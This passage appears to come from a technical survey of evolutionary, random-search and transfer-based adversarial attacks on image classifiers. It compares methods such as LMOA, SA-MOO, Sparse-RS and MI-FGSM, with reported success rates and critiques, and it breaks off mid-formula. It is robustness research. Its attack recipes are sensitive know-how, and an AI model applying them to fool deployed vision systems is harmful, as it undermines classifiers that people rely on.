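Suzuki and colleagues used a version of MOEA/D to attack a small network trained on CIFAR-10, starting from an image of a frog that the network recognised with 99.3% confidence. The search had 3,072 variables, a population of 500 and 1,000 generations. It found perturbations that changed from 15 to over 400 of the 1,024 pixels, and the three shown in the paper all made the network classify the frog as a deer. Some of this variety came from the initial population, which they seeded with eight groups ranging from a few strongly altered pixels to many faintly altered ones. The algorithm updates about a fifth of the subproblems in each generation, so this image took roughly 100,000 queries.

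On the same frog, one perturbation from the Pareto front kept the probability of "frog" below 6% at all nine rotation angles tested, from −60 to +60 degrees. At two of those angles, the classifier already mistook the clean image for a cat.

Both encodings fooled VGG16 on a photograph of a tabby cat, even when other cat breeds counted as correct answers. Judging from the pictures, the wave encoding with ten recipes gave a less conspicuous pattern.

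The wave encoding also fooled VGG16 on all five additional photographs. VGG16 labelled an airliner as an aircraft carrier with 94.9% confidence. Its confidence in the other new labels was much lower, such as 22.5% for labelling a plastic bag as a sock.

These experiments show that the method can produce varied perturbations without gradients, but they do not include a success rate over a dataset or a comparison with another black-box attack using the same number of queries. An image can also meet the cap on true-class probability and still be classified correctly. The cap in the CIFAR-10 experiment was 0.2, but with ten classes, a true class at 0.19 still ranks first if the other nine have 0.09 each. The margin avoids this problem because it compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class.

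At about the same time, Deng, Zhang and Wang (2019) developed a similar attack, MOEA-APGA, in *A multi-objective examples generation approach to fool the deep neural networks*. It evolves a varied set of perturbations for attack strength and imperceptibility, then uses a filtering step to pick one for the adversarial example. The attack can aim for a chosen wrong label. They tested four ways of perturbing the image, all on MNIST's handwritten digits, which are far smaller images than photographs.

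### The problem of 150,528 variables

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a search without gradients has to find the right direction to change each one. In the linear example from the first section, changing every value in the right direction moved the score by 10.5. With random directions, the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 388 here, so the score moves by about 0.007 × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.027, or 1/388 as much. An evolutionary search starts from something like the random case and has to increase the effect through selection.

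LMOA, the attack Wang, Yin and colleagues describe in *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021), reduces the problem partly by changing only pixels in the regions that matter most to the predicted class. It finds these regions by running the image through a surrogate model, the small network SqueezeNet, and computing a class activation map. The attacker therefore needs a model of their own, although Wang, Yin and colleagues report that the choice of model makes little difference.

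The evolutionary search then looks for perturbations that leave most of the remaining pixels unchanged. Each candidate consists of two lists. One contains a 0 or 1 for each value, to switch its change off or on, and the other contains the amount of the change. Two small neural networks learn from the current non-dominated candidates to compress these lists into much shorter ones. The algorithm can then apply crossover and mutation to the short versions and expand the results into full perturbations. Otherwise, the algorithm closely resembles NSGA-II. It minimises the true-class probability and the l2 norm of the perturbation.

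LMOA runs a population of 50 for 200 generations, which takes 10,000 queries per image. Wang, Yin and colleagues tested it on 2,000 ImageNet photographs against two target classifiers. One of these, ResNet-101, labelled 77.1% of the clean images correctly.

| Attack on ResNet-101 | Queries per image | Images still labelled correctly | Mean l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack (uses labels only) | 125,000 | 30% | 0.036 |
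| ZOO (estimates gradients from scores) | 264,170 | 10% | 4.82 |
| FGSM (white-box) | none | 20% | 0.70 |
| LMOA | 10,000 | 0% | 3.96 |

LMOA beats ZOO in every column. It also succeeds more often than Boundary Attack with far fewer queries, but its perturbations are about 110 times as large. Wang, Yin and colleagues write that LMOA generates fewer perturbations than the other attacks, but these norms contradict that claim for both Boundary Attack and FGSM. Nobody compared the attacks at a matched success rate. LMOA and Boundary Attack can fairly be described as different trade-offs between success rate, query count and perturbation size.

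LMOA also did better than the attack by Suzuki and colleagues on 30 photographs. It fooled ResNet-101 and Inception-v3 on every image, while the other attack failed on two images against ResNet-101 and five against Inception-v3. LMOA's noise was also harder to see in the published pictures. There is less evidence on why it does better. The comparison with standard NSGA-II used two images, and the test of the attention map used one. Standard NSGA-II also fooled the classifiers, but its perturbations had larger norms. The starting population had a large effect as well. Wang, Yin and colleagues multiply the initial random perturbations by 0.2, and without this step the final noise is much more visible. If the factor is too small, the attack starts to fail.

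Another way to reduce the number of variables is to search the inputs of an image generator. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) does this with a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of numbers into an image. The search reached success rates of up to 75% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Five searches on the same classifiers

If the attacker wants to change few pixels, the candidate can be a list of those pixels and their new colours. *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2024) compares five evolutionary searches that use this encoding. Each search begins with very short lists, then adds pixels, deletes them or changes their colours.

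Colour changes follow differential evolution, which adds a scaled difference between two candidates to a third. The scaling factor is 0.8, so candidate values of 100, 180 and 130 give 100 + 0.8 × (180 − 130) = 140.

GADE, one of the five searches, has a single objective. It lowers the gap between the two highest confidences until the label changes, then raises the confidence in the wrong label. The other four add the number of changed pixels as a second objective and use survival rules from NSGA-II, MOEA/D, NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA. NSGA-III replaces crowding distance with reference directions, and AGE-MOEA estimates the curvature of the front to measure the spread.

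Bartlett and colleagues attacked three ResNets and two VGG networks. They chose 150 ImageNet photographs that VGG-19 labelled correctly with 80–90% confidence, and ran every search ten times on each combination of image and network, for a total of 37,500 runs. Each run had a population of 20 and a limit of 600 generations, so it could test about 12,000 candidates. After succeeding, a run continued for 20 more generations.

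GADE succeeded most often and was the fastest. The NSGA-II version changed the fewest pixels, and statistical tests supported both findings. GADE changed the second-fewest, although it was not designed to minimise that number. It starts from short lists and stops soon after it succeeds, which may be enough to keep the number low. The NSGA-III and AGE-MOEA versions changed more pixels than GADE, and the MOEA/D version changed by far the most. So adding an explicit second goal did not reliably make perturbations smaller, and the choice of algorithm mattered more.

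The MOEA/D version also took a long time per run. Bartlett and colleagues attribute this to its selection step, which they say takes a lot of computation, but Zhang and Li had designed MOEA/D to need less computation per generation than NSGA-II. The long run time may be due to the implementation or to the thousands of pixels in its candidates.

A simple clean-up step removed much of the difference between the searches. It picks a changed pixel, moves its colour back towards the original in steps of 20%, and stops before the label reverts. A pixel that returns fully to its original colour is removed from the list of changed pixels. The results for a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel were as follows.

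| Search | Pixels changed | Pixels changed after clean-up | Repetitions of the clean-up step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADE (one goal) | 28 | 3 | 85 |
| NSGA-II version | 16 | 2 | 47 |
| NSGA-III version | 20 | 5 | 48 |
| AGE-MOEA version | 48 | 9 | 102 |
| MOEA/D version | 6,098 | 3 | 7,739 |

The worst starting point matched GADE, but only after a very long clean-up. For this image, at least, the single-goal search with a short clean-up came within one pixel of the best result.

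Nobody tested whether people notice these changes. The searches tended to turn pixels black, and a few black dots on a pale background can be easy to spot. The l0 norm does not measure colour. Bartlett and colleagues suggest adding colour difference as a third goal.

### Single-goal searches in 2026

Two studies from 2026 work with the same two concerns, success and size, but put them into one formula.

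Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, evolve a universal perturbation, a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. One form of an earlier version of the attack, from 2024, maximised misclassification under a fixed limit on visibility, while another searched for a Pareto front of high misclassification and low visibility. The single-goal form did better. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues suggest that this is because a Pareto search uses part of its population on patterns that are too visible to use, while a limit concentrates the search on acceptable ones. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and it assumes that the attacker knows in advance how much visibility is acceptable.

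Their own formula softens the limit:

fitness = misclassification − λ · max( 0, ‖δ‖ − ε )

A pattern within the budget ε receives no penalty, and a larger one receives a penalty proportional to the excess. The budget shrinks from 85 to 35 over 64 generations, passing 54.5 at the halfway point. These values are l2 norms, measured on the rescaled pixel values that the network receives. The method also turns off NSGA-II's built-in elitism, the rule that the best candidates always survive. With elitism on, a large pattern from the first generation had ranked best for the whole run.

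They evolved the pattern on GoogLeNet only and then applied it to two other networks as well.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the pattern added |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.8% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 30.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 58.2% |

The 2024 version brought GoogLeNet down to 44.6% after 1,408 generations, with a mean squared change of 394 per pixel value, compared with under 50 here. On the 0–255 scale, these are typical changes of about 20 and 7 steps. Most of the improvement during the run came from making the perturbation smaller. In the published illustration, the norm fell from about 110 to 40 between the first generation and the last, while the misclassification rate rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. With 50 candidates, each tested on 64 images per generation, the search needs about 205,000 runs of the classifier, but the attacker can reuse the result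 on every image.

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, first tested whether the problem has many separate optima by running a simple local search from 1,000 random seeds per image. The search alters one value at a time until the label changes, then shrinks each change as far as it can. Different seeds led to perturbations of different quality, so a search that only improves one candidate locally can get stuck. Suzuki and colleagues had suspected this and saw it as a reason to use a population.

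Using populations did not solve the problem, however. Zarzecki and Arabas tested seven optimisers, including a classical evolutionary algorithm and four versions of differential evolution. Each maximised the cross-entropy loss minus α times the squared l2 norm, within an l∞ budget ε. A population of 500 and a limit of 500 iterations allowed up to 250,000 evaluations.

At ε = 0.01, every attack on ImageNet and almost every attack on CIFAR-10 failed. The best success rates were 82% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet at ε = 0.1, and 97% and 100% at ε = 0.2. These budgets are large compared with the benchmark from the first section, where iterative FGSM fooled its own surrogate almost every time at ε = 0.063. The success rates also move in steps of 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on ImageNet, which corresponds to small samples of 77 and 20 images.

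At ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, raising the size penalty α from 0 to 0.1 increased the classical evolutionary algorithm's success rate from 25% to 61%, even though the penalty allows no new perturbations. With α = 0, every success on CIFAR-10 came at the first query counted, which suggests that the random starting noise produced these successes and the search added little. Zarzecki and Arabas used default settings throughout, so tuned versions could do considerably better.

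### Is the front worth its queries?

An evolutionary search for the front leaves the choice of trade-off until the end. It also allows goals that have no usable gradient, such as a pixel count, and can reveal different ways in which a classifier fails. However, solutions with different goal values may still have similar perturbations. In the frog experiment, two of the three perturbations shown had similar patterns despite their different norms. Dong and colleagues treat a spread of goal values and a variety of perturbations as separate aims, and point to quality-diversity methods, which are designed to keep good candidates that behave differently from one another.

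Many users of these methods keep only one solution from the front. MOEA-APGA filters its population down to one perturbation, Wang, Yin and colleagues keep the successful example with the smallest l1 norm, and Bartlett and colleagues keep the one with the fewest changed pixels. In the last two cases, the attacker is looking for the smallest perturbation that works, which a single-objective search can pursue directly.

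The obvious alternative is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which uses plain random search to optimise only the loss, with the perturbation budget as a fixed limit. According to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), each step changes a square patch of the image at a random position, always using the full budget, and the attack keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. Their shape suits networks that process images through small square filters. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous l∞ attack. In some standard tests, it even beat white-box attacks.

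Square Attack improves a single candidate, so 10,000 queries allow nearly 10,000 successive attempts. A population of 50 gets 200 generations from the same number, but it can supply up to 50 trade-offs, while each run of Square Attack covers one perturbation budget. Based on NIST's figure of under 1,000 queries for recent black-box attacks, one LMOA run uses as many queries as ten single-goal runs at ten different budgets. Those ten runs would also trace a front, with fewer points but more queries for each. Neither Wang, Yin and colleagues nor Bartlett and colleagues included Square Attack in their comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which front would be better.

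## Should an attack succeed first and shrink its perturbation afterwards?

An evolutionary search that treats success and size as equal objectives keeps many perturbations that are useless to an attacker. The smaller a perturbation is, the fewer candidates can dominate it, so tiny perturbations that don't change the label can survive for many generations. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* adds the unperturbed image, which always stays on the Pareto front, to the first population. Such candidates take up places in the population, and testing their descendants uses queries.

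An alternative is to rank the goals in a lexicographic ordering, where the second goal matters only between candidates that tie on the first. For an attack, success comes first and perturbation size second. Success has to be measured as yes or no. If the first goal were the loss itself, two candidates would almost never tie, and the attack would keep lowering the loss without ever shrinking the perturbation.

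The reverse priority is also possible. PGD and the constrained universal attack that Wang and colleagues describe both fix the size limit first.

### Sparse attacks and the price of changing few pixels

Most tests of the success-first rule come from sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels. The fewer pixels an attack changes, the more it usually has to change each one. In the linear example from the first section, the average weight was 0.01, so changing all 150 colour values in fifty pixels by the full brightness range moves the score by 1.5. Changing all 150,528 values in the image by 0.001 of that range has about the same effect. A sparse attacker can reduce the change needed per pixel by picking the pixels with the largest weights, but each one still has to change more than it would if the attack were spread over the whole image.

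Sparse attacks typically change pixels enough for a person to notice, as Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Their own attack can make the changes much harder to see by restricting them to regions where the image already varies a lot and avoiding horizontal and vertical edges.

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a black-box attack based on random search, does not try to keep the changes small. It fixes the number of pixels k in advance and always uses all k. The attack starts with k random pixels and sets each of their colour channels to 0 or 1. At every step it swaps some of the chosen pixels for new ones, gives these random extreme colours, and keeps the result only if the loss falls. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on.

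With a limit of k = 50 pixels and 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS raised the error of two ImageNet classifiers to 98.2% (VGG-16) and 95.8% (ResNet-50). The best white-box attack with the same pixel limit, a version of PGD, reached 87.0% and 81.2%. ADMM, a black-box attack that first looks for a successful perturbation and then reduces its pixel count, reached only 30.3% and 29.0%, so putting success first is evidently not enough if the search is weak.

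### How SA-MOO works

*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation* (Williams and Li, 2023) presents SA-MOO, an attack that tries to change few pixels while also keeping the changes small. It needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its gradients. In principle it has three objectives: the loss, the l2 norm and the l0 norm.

SA-MOO removes one of these goals by allowing only the values −1, 0 and 1 in the perturbation. Each non-zero value then adds 1 to the squared l2 norm, so a perturbation that changes 18 colour values has a squared norm of 18. Lowering the l2 norm therefore means changing fewer values, so the attack no longer needs l0 as a separate goal.

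The substitution is exact for colour values but only approximate for pixels. Changing one colour channel by 1 in each of ten pixels gives a squared l2 norm of 10, while changing all three channels by 1 in each of four pixels gives 12. The first perturbation therefore has the smaller l2 norm, although it alters more pixels. Clipping makes the substitution even less accurate. If an attack adds 1 to a brightness of 0.3, it must clip the result from 1.3 to 1 to keep the image valid, so the actual change is 0.7.

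To compare two perturbations, Williams and Li replace ordinary Pareto dominance with a rule of their own. Perturbation i dominates perturbation j in any of three cases:

- i fools the classifier and j does not;
- both fool it, and i has the smaller l2 norm;
- neither fools it, and i has the lower loss.

For a targeted attack, fooling the classifier means obtaining the chosen label.

The rule gives a different result on the eight invented candidates from the NSGA-II example. It ranks the successes by perturbation size (D, G, E) and then the failures by margin (F, H, B, C, A). With four places available, D, G, E and F survive, whereas NSGA-II discarded D, the smallest success.

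SA-MOO has a population of two candidates. In each generation, the two exchange some of their pixels (crossover), and the attack then replaces a share of each child's pixels with random ones (mutation). Each new colour value has a 30% chance of being 0. The attack evaluates the two children and keeps the best two of the four candidates. Williams and Li allowed 1,000 queries per attack on CIFAR-10, enough for about 500 generations, and 5,000 on ImageNet. They limited the number of changed pixels to 24 on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

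### What the ordering rule contributes

Williams and Li also ran SA-MOO with ordinary dominance, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. For a second comparison, they gave Sparse-RS the new rule and allowed it to use zeros. The table shows success rates on three CIFAR-10 classifiers, two of them trained on adversarial examples. Each test used 1,000 images, with five target classes per image for targeted attacks.

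| Classifier | Attack type | SA-MOO | SA-MOO with ordinary dominance | Adapted Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventionally trained | targeted | 83.3% | 8.4% | 83.1% |
| Conventionally trained | untargeted | 85.4% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained, first | targeted | 44.2% | 8.6% | 44.2% |
| Adversarially trained, first | untargeted | 84.4% | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Adversarially trained, second | targeted | 39.1% | 8.8% | 39.1% |
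| Adversarially trained, second | untargeted | 76.9% | 74.0% | 76.1% |

Two captions in the paper seem to be wrong. The caption for the adversarially trained classifiers labels the low success rates as untargeted, but the text and the other results show that they belong to targeted attacks. The conventionally trained classifier has two sets of results, one with a random-noise defence and one without, and the caption may have them swapped. It assigns the figures above to the undefended classifier, but the targeted figures in the other set are slightly higher, at 86.5% against 9.0%, even though the text says that the defence lowers success. The ordering rule has about the same effect in both sets.

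Ordinary dominance works almost as well as the new rule in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but very badly in targeted ones. A plausible reason is that a targeted attack needs a long series of improvements in the loss. Suppose a child halves the loss but is slightly larger than its parents. Under ordinary dominance it dominates neither parent, and it may be discarded because the population has only two places. The attack can then progress only through children that lower the loss without being larger. Under the new rule the child dominates both parents, because size doesn't count until the attack succeeds. Williams and Li did not test this explanation or try ordinary dominance with a larger population, so it may work better in general than their result suggests.

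The pixel counts support the idea that the search stalls. On the first adversarially trained classifier, successful targeted attacks under ordinary dominance changed 23.5 pixels on average. A random starting perturbation already changes about 23.4, since each of its 24 pixels has a 2.7% chance of drawing three zeros and staying unchanged. Under the new rule, the average fell to 18.4.

On ImageNet, where all the attacks were untargeted, the new rule mainly affected perturbation size. Against one adversarially trained classifier, success was 99.2% with the rule and 99.1% without it, but the reported l2 figures were 45 and 68. These cannot be plain l2 norms, because a 150-pixel perturbation can have a norm of at most about 21, but they fit squared norms measured after clipping. The rule made a larger difference to success on the undefended ResNet-50, where success was 97.6% with the rule and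 86.3% with ordinary dominance.

Adapted Sparse-RS matches SA-MOO's success rates almost everywhere with a single candidate, so SA-MOO's population adds little to success. The population may help make perturbations smaller. In the targeted attacks on the first adversarially trained classifier, SA-MOO changed 18.4 pixels and adapted Sparse-RS changed 21.2. Removing crossover made no difference to SA-MOO's performance, so crossover does not explain the smaller perturbations. Without crossover, SA-MOO is close to a random search with two candidates and a good comparison rule.

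SA-MOO also beat three white-box sparse attacks, often by a wide margin, but the small query limit put those attacks at a disadvantage. According to Williams and Li, all three assume access to many queries. Within this limit, GreedyFool's perturbations were hardly sparse, changing about 1,000 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Is SA-MOO a multi-objective attack?

Williams and Li describe SA-MOO as searching for "a set of trade-off alternatives". Their rule doesn't produce one. Any two perturbations are comparable unless they tie, so all candidates fall into a single order and each "front" normally contains one of them. A single number gives the same ranking:

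score(δ) = ‖δ‖₂ if the attack succeeds, and M + L(δ) if it fails

Here L is the loss, which is never negative for a failed attack, and M is a constant larger than any possible perturbation. Minimising this score leads to the smallest perturbation that works, which is also the target of the minimum-norm attacks in the second section. SA-MOO states the problem as multi-objective, but it searches for only one point on the front.

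Once both members of the population are successes, no failure can replace them, so the search cannot pass through a failing perturbation to reach a smaller successful one. The rule also does not reward fooling the classifier by a wide margin, and shrinking tends to leave the example just past the point where the label changes. An attacker who needs a more confident misclassification can redefine success as a margin below some negative value.

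A white-box attack, σ-zero, puts the same priority into a formula that gradient descent can handle. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, minimise

L(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where d is the number of colour values and σ = 0.001. The sum approximates l0: a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. After division by d it lies between 0 and 1. The loss L is the lead of the true class in logits plus 1 while the label is correct, and 0 once it is wrong. No failure can therefore score better than a success.

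The added 1 has zero gradient, so it does not steer the search. While the attack fails, the gradient of the logit lead pushes the image towards a wrong label. After success that gradient is zero, and only the size term steers the search. σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after each success and lowering it after each failure. On a robust ImageNet classifier, with at most 100 changed colour values, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images and Sparse-RS on 45.9%, although Sparse-RS had twice as many steps but no access to gradients.

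### Success as a constraint, with two goals left over

An attack can put success first and still produce a front if at least two goals remain. For example, in Deb and colleagues' version of dominance for constrained problems, a candidate that meets the constraints beats one that doesn't, and between two that don't, the one with the smaller violation wins. Ordinary Pareto dominance applies between candidates that meet the constraints. If success is the constraint and perturbation size is the only goal, this is essentially SA-MOO's rule. If both l0 and l2 are goals, the successful candidates form a front, much like the l0 and l1 pair in the previous section.

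*Imperceptible and Sparse Adversarial Attacks via a Dual-Population-Based Constrained Evolutionary Algorithm* (Tian, Pan and colleagues, 2022) treats attack success as a constraint and minimises the l0 and l2 distances. The attack evolves two populations, one to find successful attacks and the other to minimise both distances. Small perturbations that fail can therefore stay in the search without displacing successful ones, which SA-MOO's rule does not allow. Tian and colleagues report high success rates and a better balance between l0 and l2 than earlier methods. Williams and Li cite this attack but do not compare SA-MOO with it, so it is unclear which does better under a tight query limit.

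Finding the right pixels remains hard for any search of this kind. In *An Evolutionary Algorithm with Probabilistic Annealing for Large-scale Sparse Multi-objective Optimization*, Shao, Sun and colleagues (2026) list adversarial attacks among the problems whose best solutions have only a few non-zero variables. They write that existing multi-objective algorithms struggle to identify those variables within a limited number of evaluations.

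### Sparse attacks since SA-MOO

Later attacks have outperformed Sparse-RS, SA-MOO's closest rival, but the main ones have not been tested against SA-MOO itself. Most of these attacks fix the number of perturbed pixels in advance and never shrink the perturbation.

BruSLeAttack, from Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), is a score-based black-box attack. It draws one image of random colours and searches only for which pixels to copy from it into the original. During the search, it records how often swapping out each changed pixel failed to lower the loss, uses this to estimate how much the pixel matters, and tends to keep the influential ones. It was more successful than Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries, and *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still treats it as the state of the art for sparse score-based attacks.

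The newest results for attacks with access to gradients come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026). Its attack, GRS, is a random search like Sparse-RS, except that the gradient suggests which pixels to add and drop and which colours to use. GRS accepts a swap only if the true loss falls. Without that condition, the model classified between 9 and 29 percentage points more images correctly, by far the largest effect of any design choice. As with SA-MOO, how the attack compared candidates mattered more than how it produced them.

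GRS was at least as strong as Sparse-RS in all 18 main tests, but used three times as much computation per step. In 17 of the tests, it also beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two white-box attacks and Sparse-RS, as a standard test of robustness to sparse changes.

These tests also show how much the query limit affected the 2023 results. One of the classifiers comes from the same robustness study as SA-MOO's second adversarially trained model, though the network may differ. It still classified 7.2% of all test images correctly under Sparse-RS and 4.6% under GRS, each with 20 pixels and 10,000 queries. SA-MOO, with up to 24 pixels but only 1,000 queries, failed on 23.1% of the images it attacked.

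On the same classifier, σ-zero left 23.3% of images correctly classified, far more than Sparse-RS, although it had beaten Sparse-RS in most of the tests in its own paper. Part of the reason may be that GRS and Sparse-RS had a limit on the number of pixels changed here, while σ-zero minimises the number of colour values changed. For σ-zero, changing all three channels of a pixel counts three times as much as changing one. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks on single values kept the number of changed values low, while attacks on whole pixels kept the number of changed pixels low.

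An attacker who sees only labels has no loss to minimise, and so has little choice but to succeed first and shrink the perturbation afterwards. Such attacks usually start from an image that already has the wrong label and restore its pixels to the original image's values. In *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network learns how many values to restore at once and in what order. Restoring large groups works early on, when many of the changes are redundant, but later it tends to bring back the correct label. The attack keeps a restoration only if the image still fools the classifier. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the perturbation to 1% of the image's values in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for SparseEvo, an evolutionary attack that also sees only labels.

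## How is a perturbation made to fool several models, including unseen ones?

A transfer attacker cannot measure success on an unseen victim, so they must use surrogate models. They can use a single surrogate and avoid fitting the perturbation too closely to it, or craft the perturbation on several surrogates at once. With several surrogates, each one's loss becomes a separate objective, and the attacker needs a rule for weighing these losses against each other.

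### Why adversarial examples transfer at all

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested in 2014 that perturbations transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a perturbation that aligns with one model's weights partly aligns with those of others.

The cosine similarity of two models' gradients measures this overlap. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed. Bui, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, measured it for four CIFAR-10 classifiers with different designs. The averages for the six pairs ranged from 0.34 to 0.44. The similarity of two random directions in a space of 3,072 colour values would typically be within about 0.02 of zero. At a similarity of 0.4, a small step along one model's gradient raises a second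 model's loss by about 40% as much as an equally long step along the second model's own gradient. All four classifiers were adversarially trained, and the overlap may be different for ordinary ones.

The rest of each gradient is specific to one model. An attack that raises its surrogate's loss as far as possible uses both the shared and the specific parts, but the specific part does not help fool the victim. This is consistent with the poor transfer of iterative FGSM in the benchmark from the first section.

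### Getting more transfer from one surrogate

MI-FGSM, the momentum attack from that benchmark, keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of its sign:

g ← μ · g + (gradient of the loss) / (l1 norm of that gradient)

x′ ← x′ + α · sign(g), followed by the usual projection

The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing each gradient by its l1 norm stops one large gradient from outweighing the others. Suppose the normalised gradient at one pixel is 4, 3, −2 and 3 over four steps, in some small unit. Iterative FGSM moves the pixel up, up, down and up. With μ = 1, the running totals are 4, 7, 5 and 8, so MI-FGSM moves it up every time. The idea is that a brief reversal is probably specific to the surrogate, while a direction that persists is more likely to be shared by other models.

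Neighbourhood sampling applies the same reasoning to nearby images. The attack averages the gradients at several random points around the current image. It then uses this average directly or, as in VMI-FGSM, corrects the current gradient towards it. Later attacks such as MEF explicitly search for flat maxima, where the loss stays high at nearby points. For example, one perturbation might reach a loss of 5 on the surrogate, but the loss drops to 1 a short distance away. Another might reach only 4, but the loss stays above 3.5 nearby. If a victim model's loss surface is slightly shifted, its loss might be about 1 for the first perturbation and 3.5 for the second.

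Input transformations change the image before the surrogate processes it. DIM randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. A perturbation that works only when every pixel is in place fails under these changes, so the attack favours patterns that still work after them. OPS combines transformations with random perturbations of the image.

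The table gives results from the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Every attack generated its examples on a surrogate model, ResNet-50, in ten steps with an l∞ budget of 16/255. The published averages include the surrogate, so the last column gives the average for only the other 12 models, five of which have defences.

| Attack | What it adds | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Vision transformer | All 12 other models |
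|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | nothing | 99.6% | 7.5% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 33.1% |
| DIM | resizing and padding | 98.7% | 27.5% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | neighbourhood sampling | 99.6% | 31.9% | 48.8% |
| BSR | shuffled, rotated blocks | 99.0% | 54.3% | 71.9% |
| MEF | search for flat maxima | 99.3% | 68.4% | 75.7% |
| OPS | transformations and sampling | 99.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |

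Success on the surrogate hardly changes from row to row, while transfer quadruples. So at this budget, the attacker can gain transfer without giving up success on the surrogate. This conclusion does not cover how visible the perturbations are.

The comparison fixes the number of steps but not the amount of computation. Many of the newer attacks compute several gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future studies report this extra computation. They also found that some attacks published after VMI-FGSM transfer less well than it does, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in the original papers.

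The ranking also depends on the set-up. In the benchmark, OPS averaged 96.5% on the seven unseen models without defences, and Admix, which blends a little of another class's image into the input, averaged 61.1%. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested both attacks on 68 undefended ImageNet models, and Admix did slightly better, with 71.1% of images mislabelled against 68.0% for OPS. That study used a smaller budget (4/255) than the benchmark and did not use the same surrogate for every attack.

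Targeted transfer is much harder. L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations at each step, had the highest average success rate among the targeted attacks in the benchmark. It made the vision transformer predict the chosen label on 41.5% of images, but succeeded on only 0.2% against an adversarially trained model.

### Equal weights and the worst case

Adding surrogates also improves transfer. In the benchmark, MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 alone averaged a 27.7% success rate on nine models, four of them transformers and five with defences. With three more convolutional networks as surrogates, it averaged 52.2% on the same nine. This is below the 69.7% that MEF reached with a single surrogate, but the two approaches can be combined.

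The attacker can average the surrogates' probabilities, logits or losses. Averaging probabilities or logits turns the ensemble into a single model, and fooling this combined model does not guarantee fooling each member. Bui and colleagues instead keep one loss fᵢ(δ) per surrogate. The attacker wants every loss to be high, so larger values are better in this section. At each step, the attack gives the surrogates weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and moves along the weighted average of the loss gradients.

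Equal weights are the simplest choice. Their weakness is that a very high loss on one model can make up for a low loss on another. Take two ten-class models and two perturbations, with these invented cross-entropy losses:

| Perturbation | Loss on model 1 | Loss on model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 6.0 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| T | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Equal weights favour S, although S fools only model 1. Its loss of 0.2 on model 2 means that model 2 still gives the true class a probability of 82%. T fools both models, because a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a true-class probability of 8%, and with ten classes at least one other class must then have a higher probability.

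The min-max rule, which Jingkang Wang and colleagues applied to attacks in 2021, prefers T. It maximises the lowest loss, much as the Tchebycheff rule judges a candidate by its worst cost. In its pure form, it puts all the weight on the model with the lowest loss at each step. To soften this, Wang's group added a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality. In the form Bui and colleagues give, the attack solves

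maximise over δ, minimise over w: Σ wᵢ fᵢ(δ) + (γ/2) · Σ (wᵢ − 1/m)²

where m is the number of models. With γ = 3 and two losses of 1.0 and 0.4, the weights come out at 0.4 and 0.6. Once the losses differ by 3 or more, the lower one gets all the weight.

The rule assumes that losses on different models are comparable, but Bui and colleagues found that this does not hold for cross-entropy. Within one architecture, a higher loss went with a higher success rate, but across architectures they saw no clear relation between the two. They did find a clear relation across architectures when they used Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss.

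### Why the weakest gradient takes over

The multiple gradient descent algorithm from the second section, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012, uses gradients instead of losses to set the weights. It selects the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible.

Take two models whose gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 4. If the first has weight w, the squared length of the combination is

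w² + 16(1 − w)²

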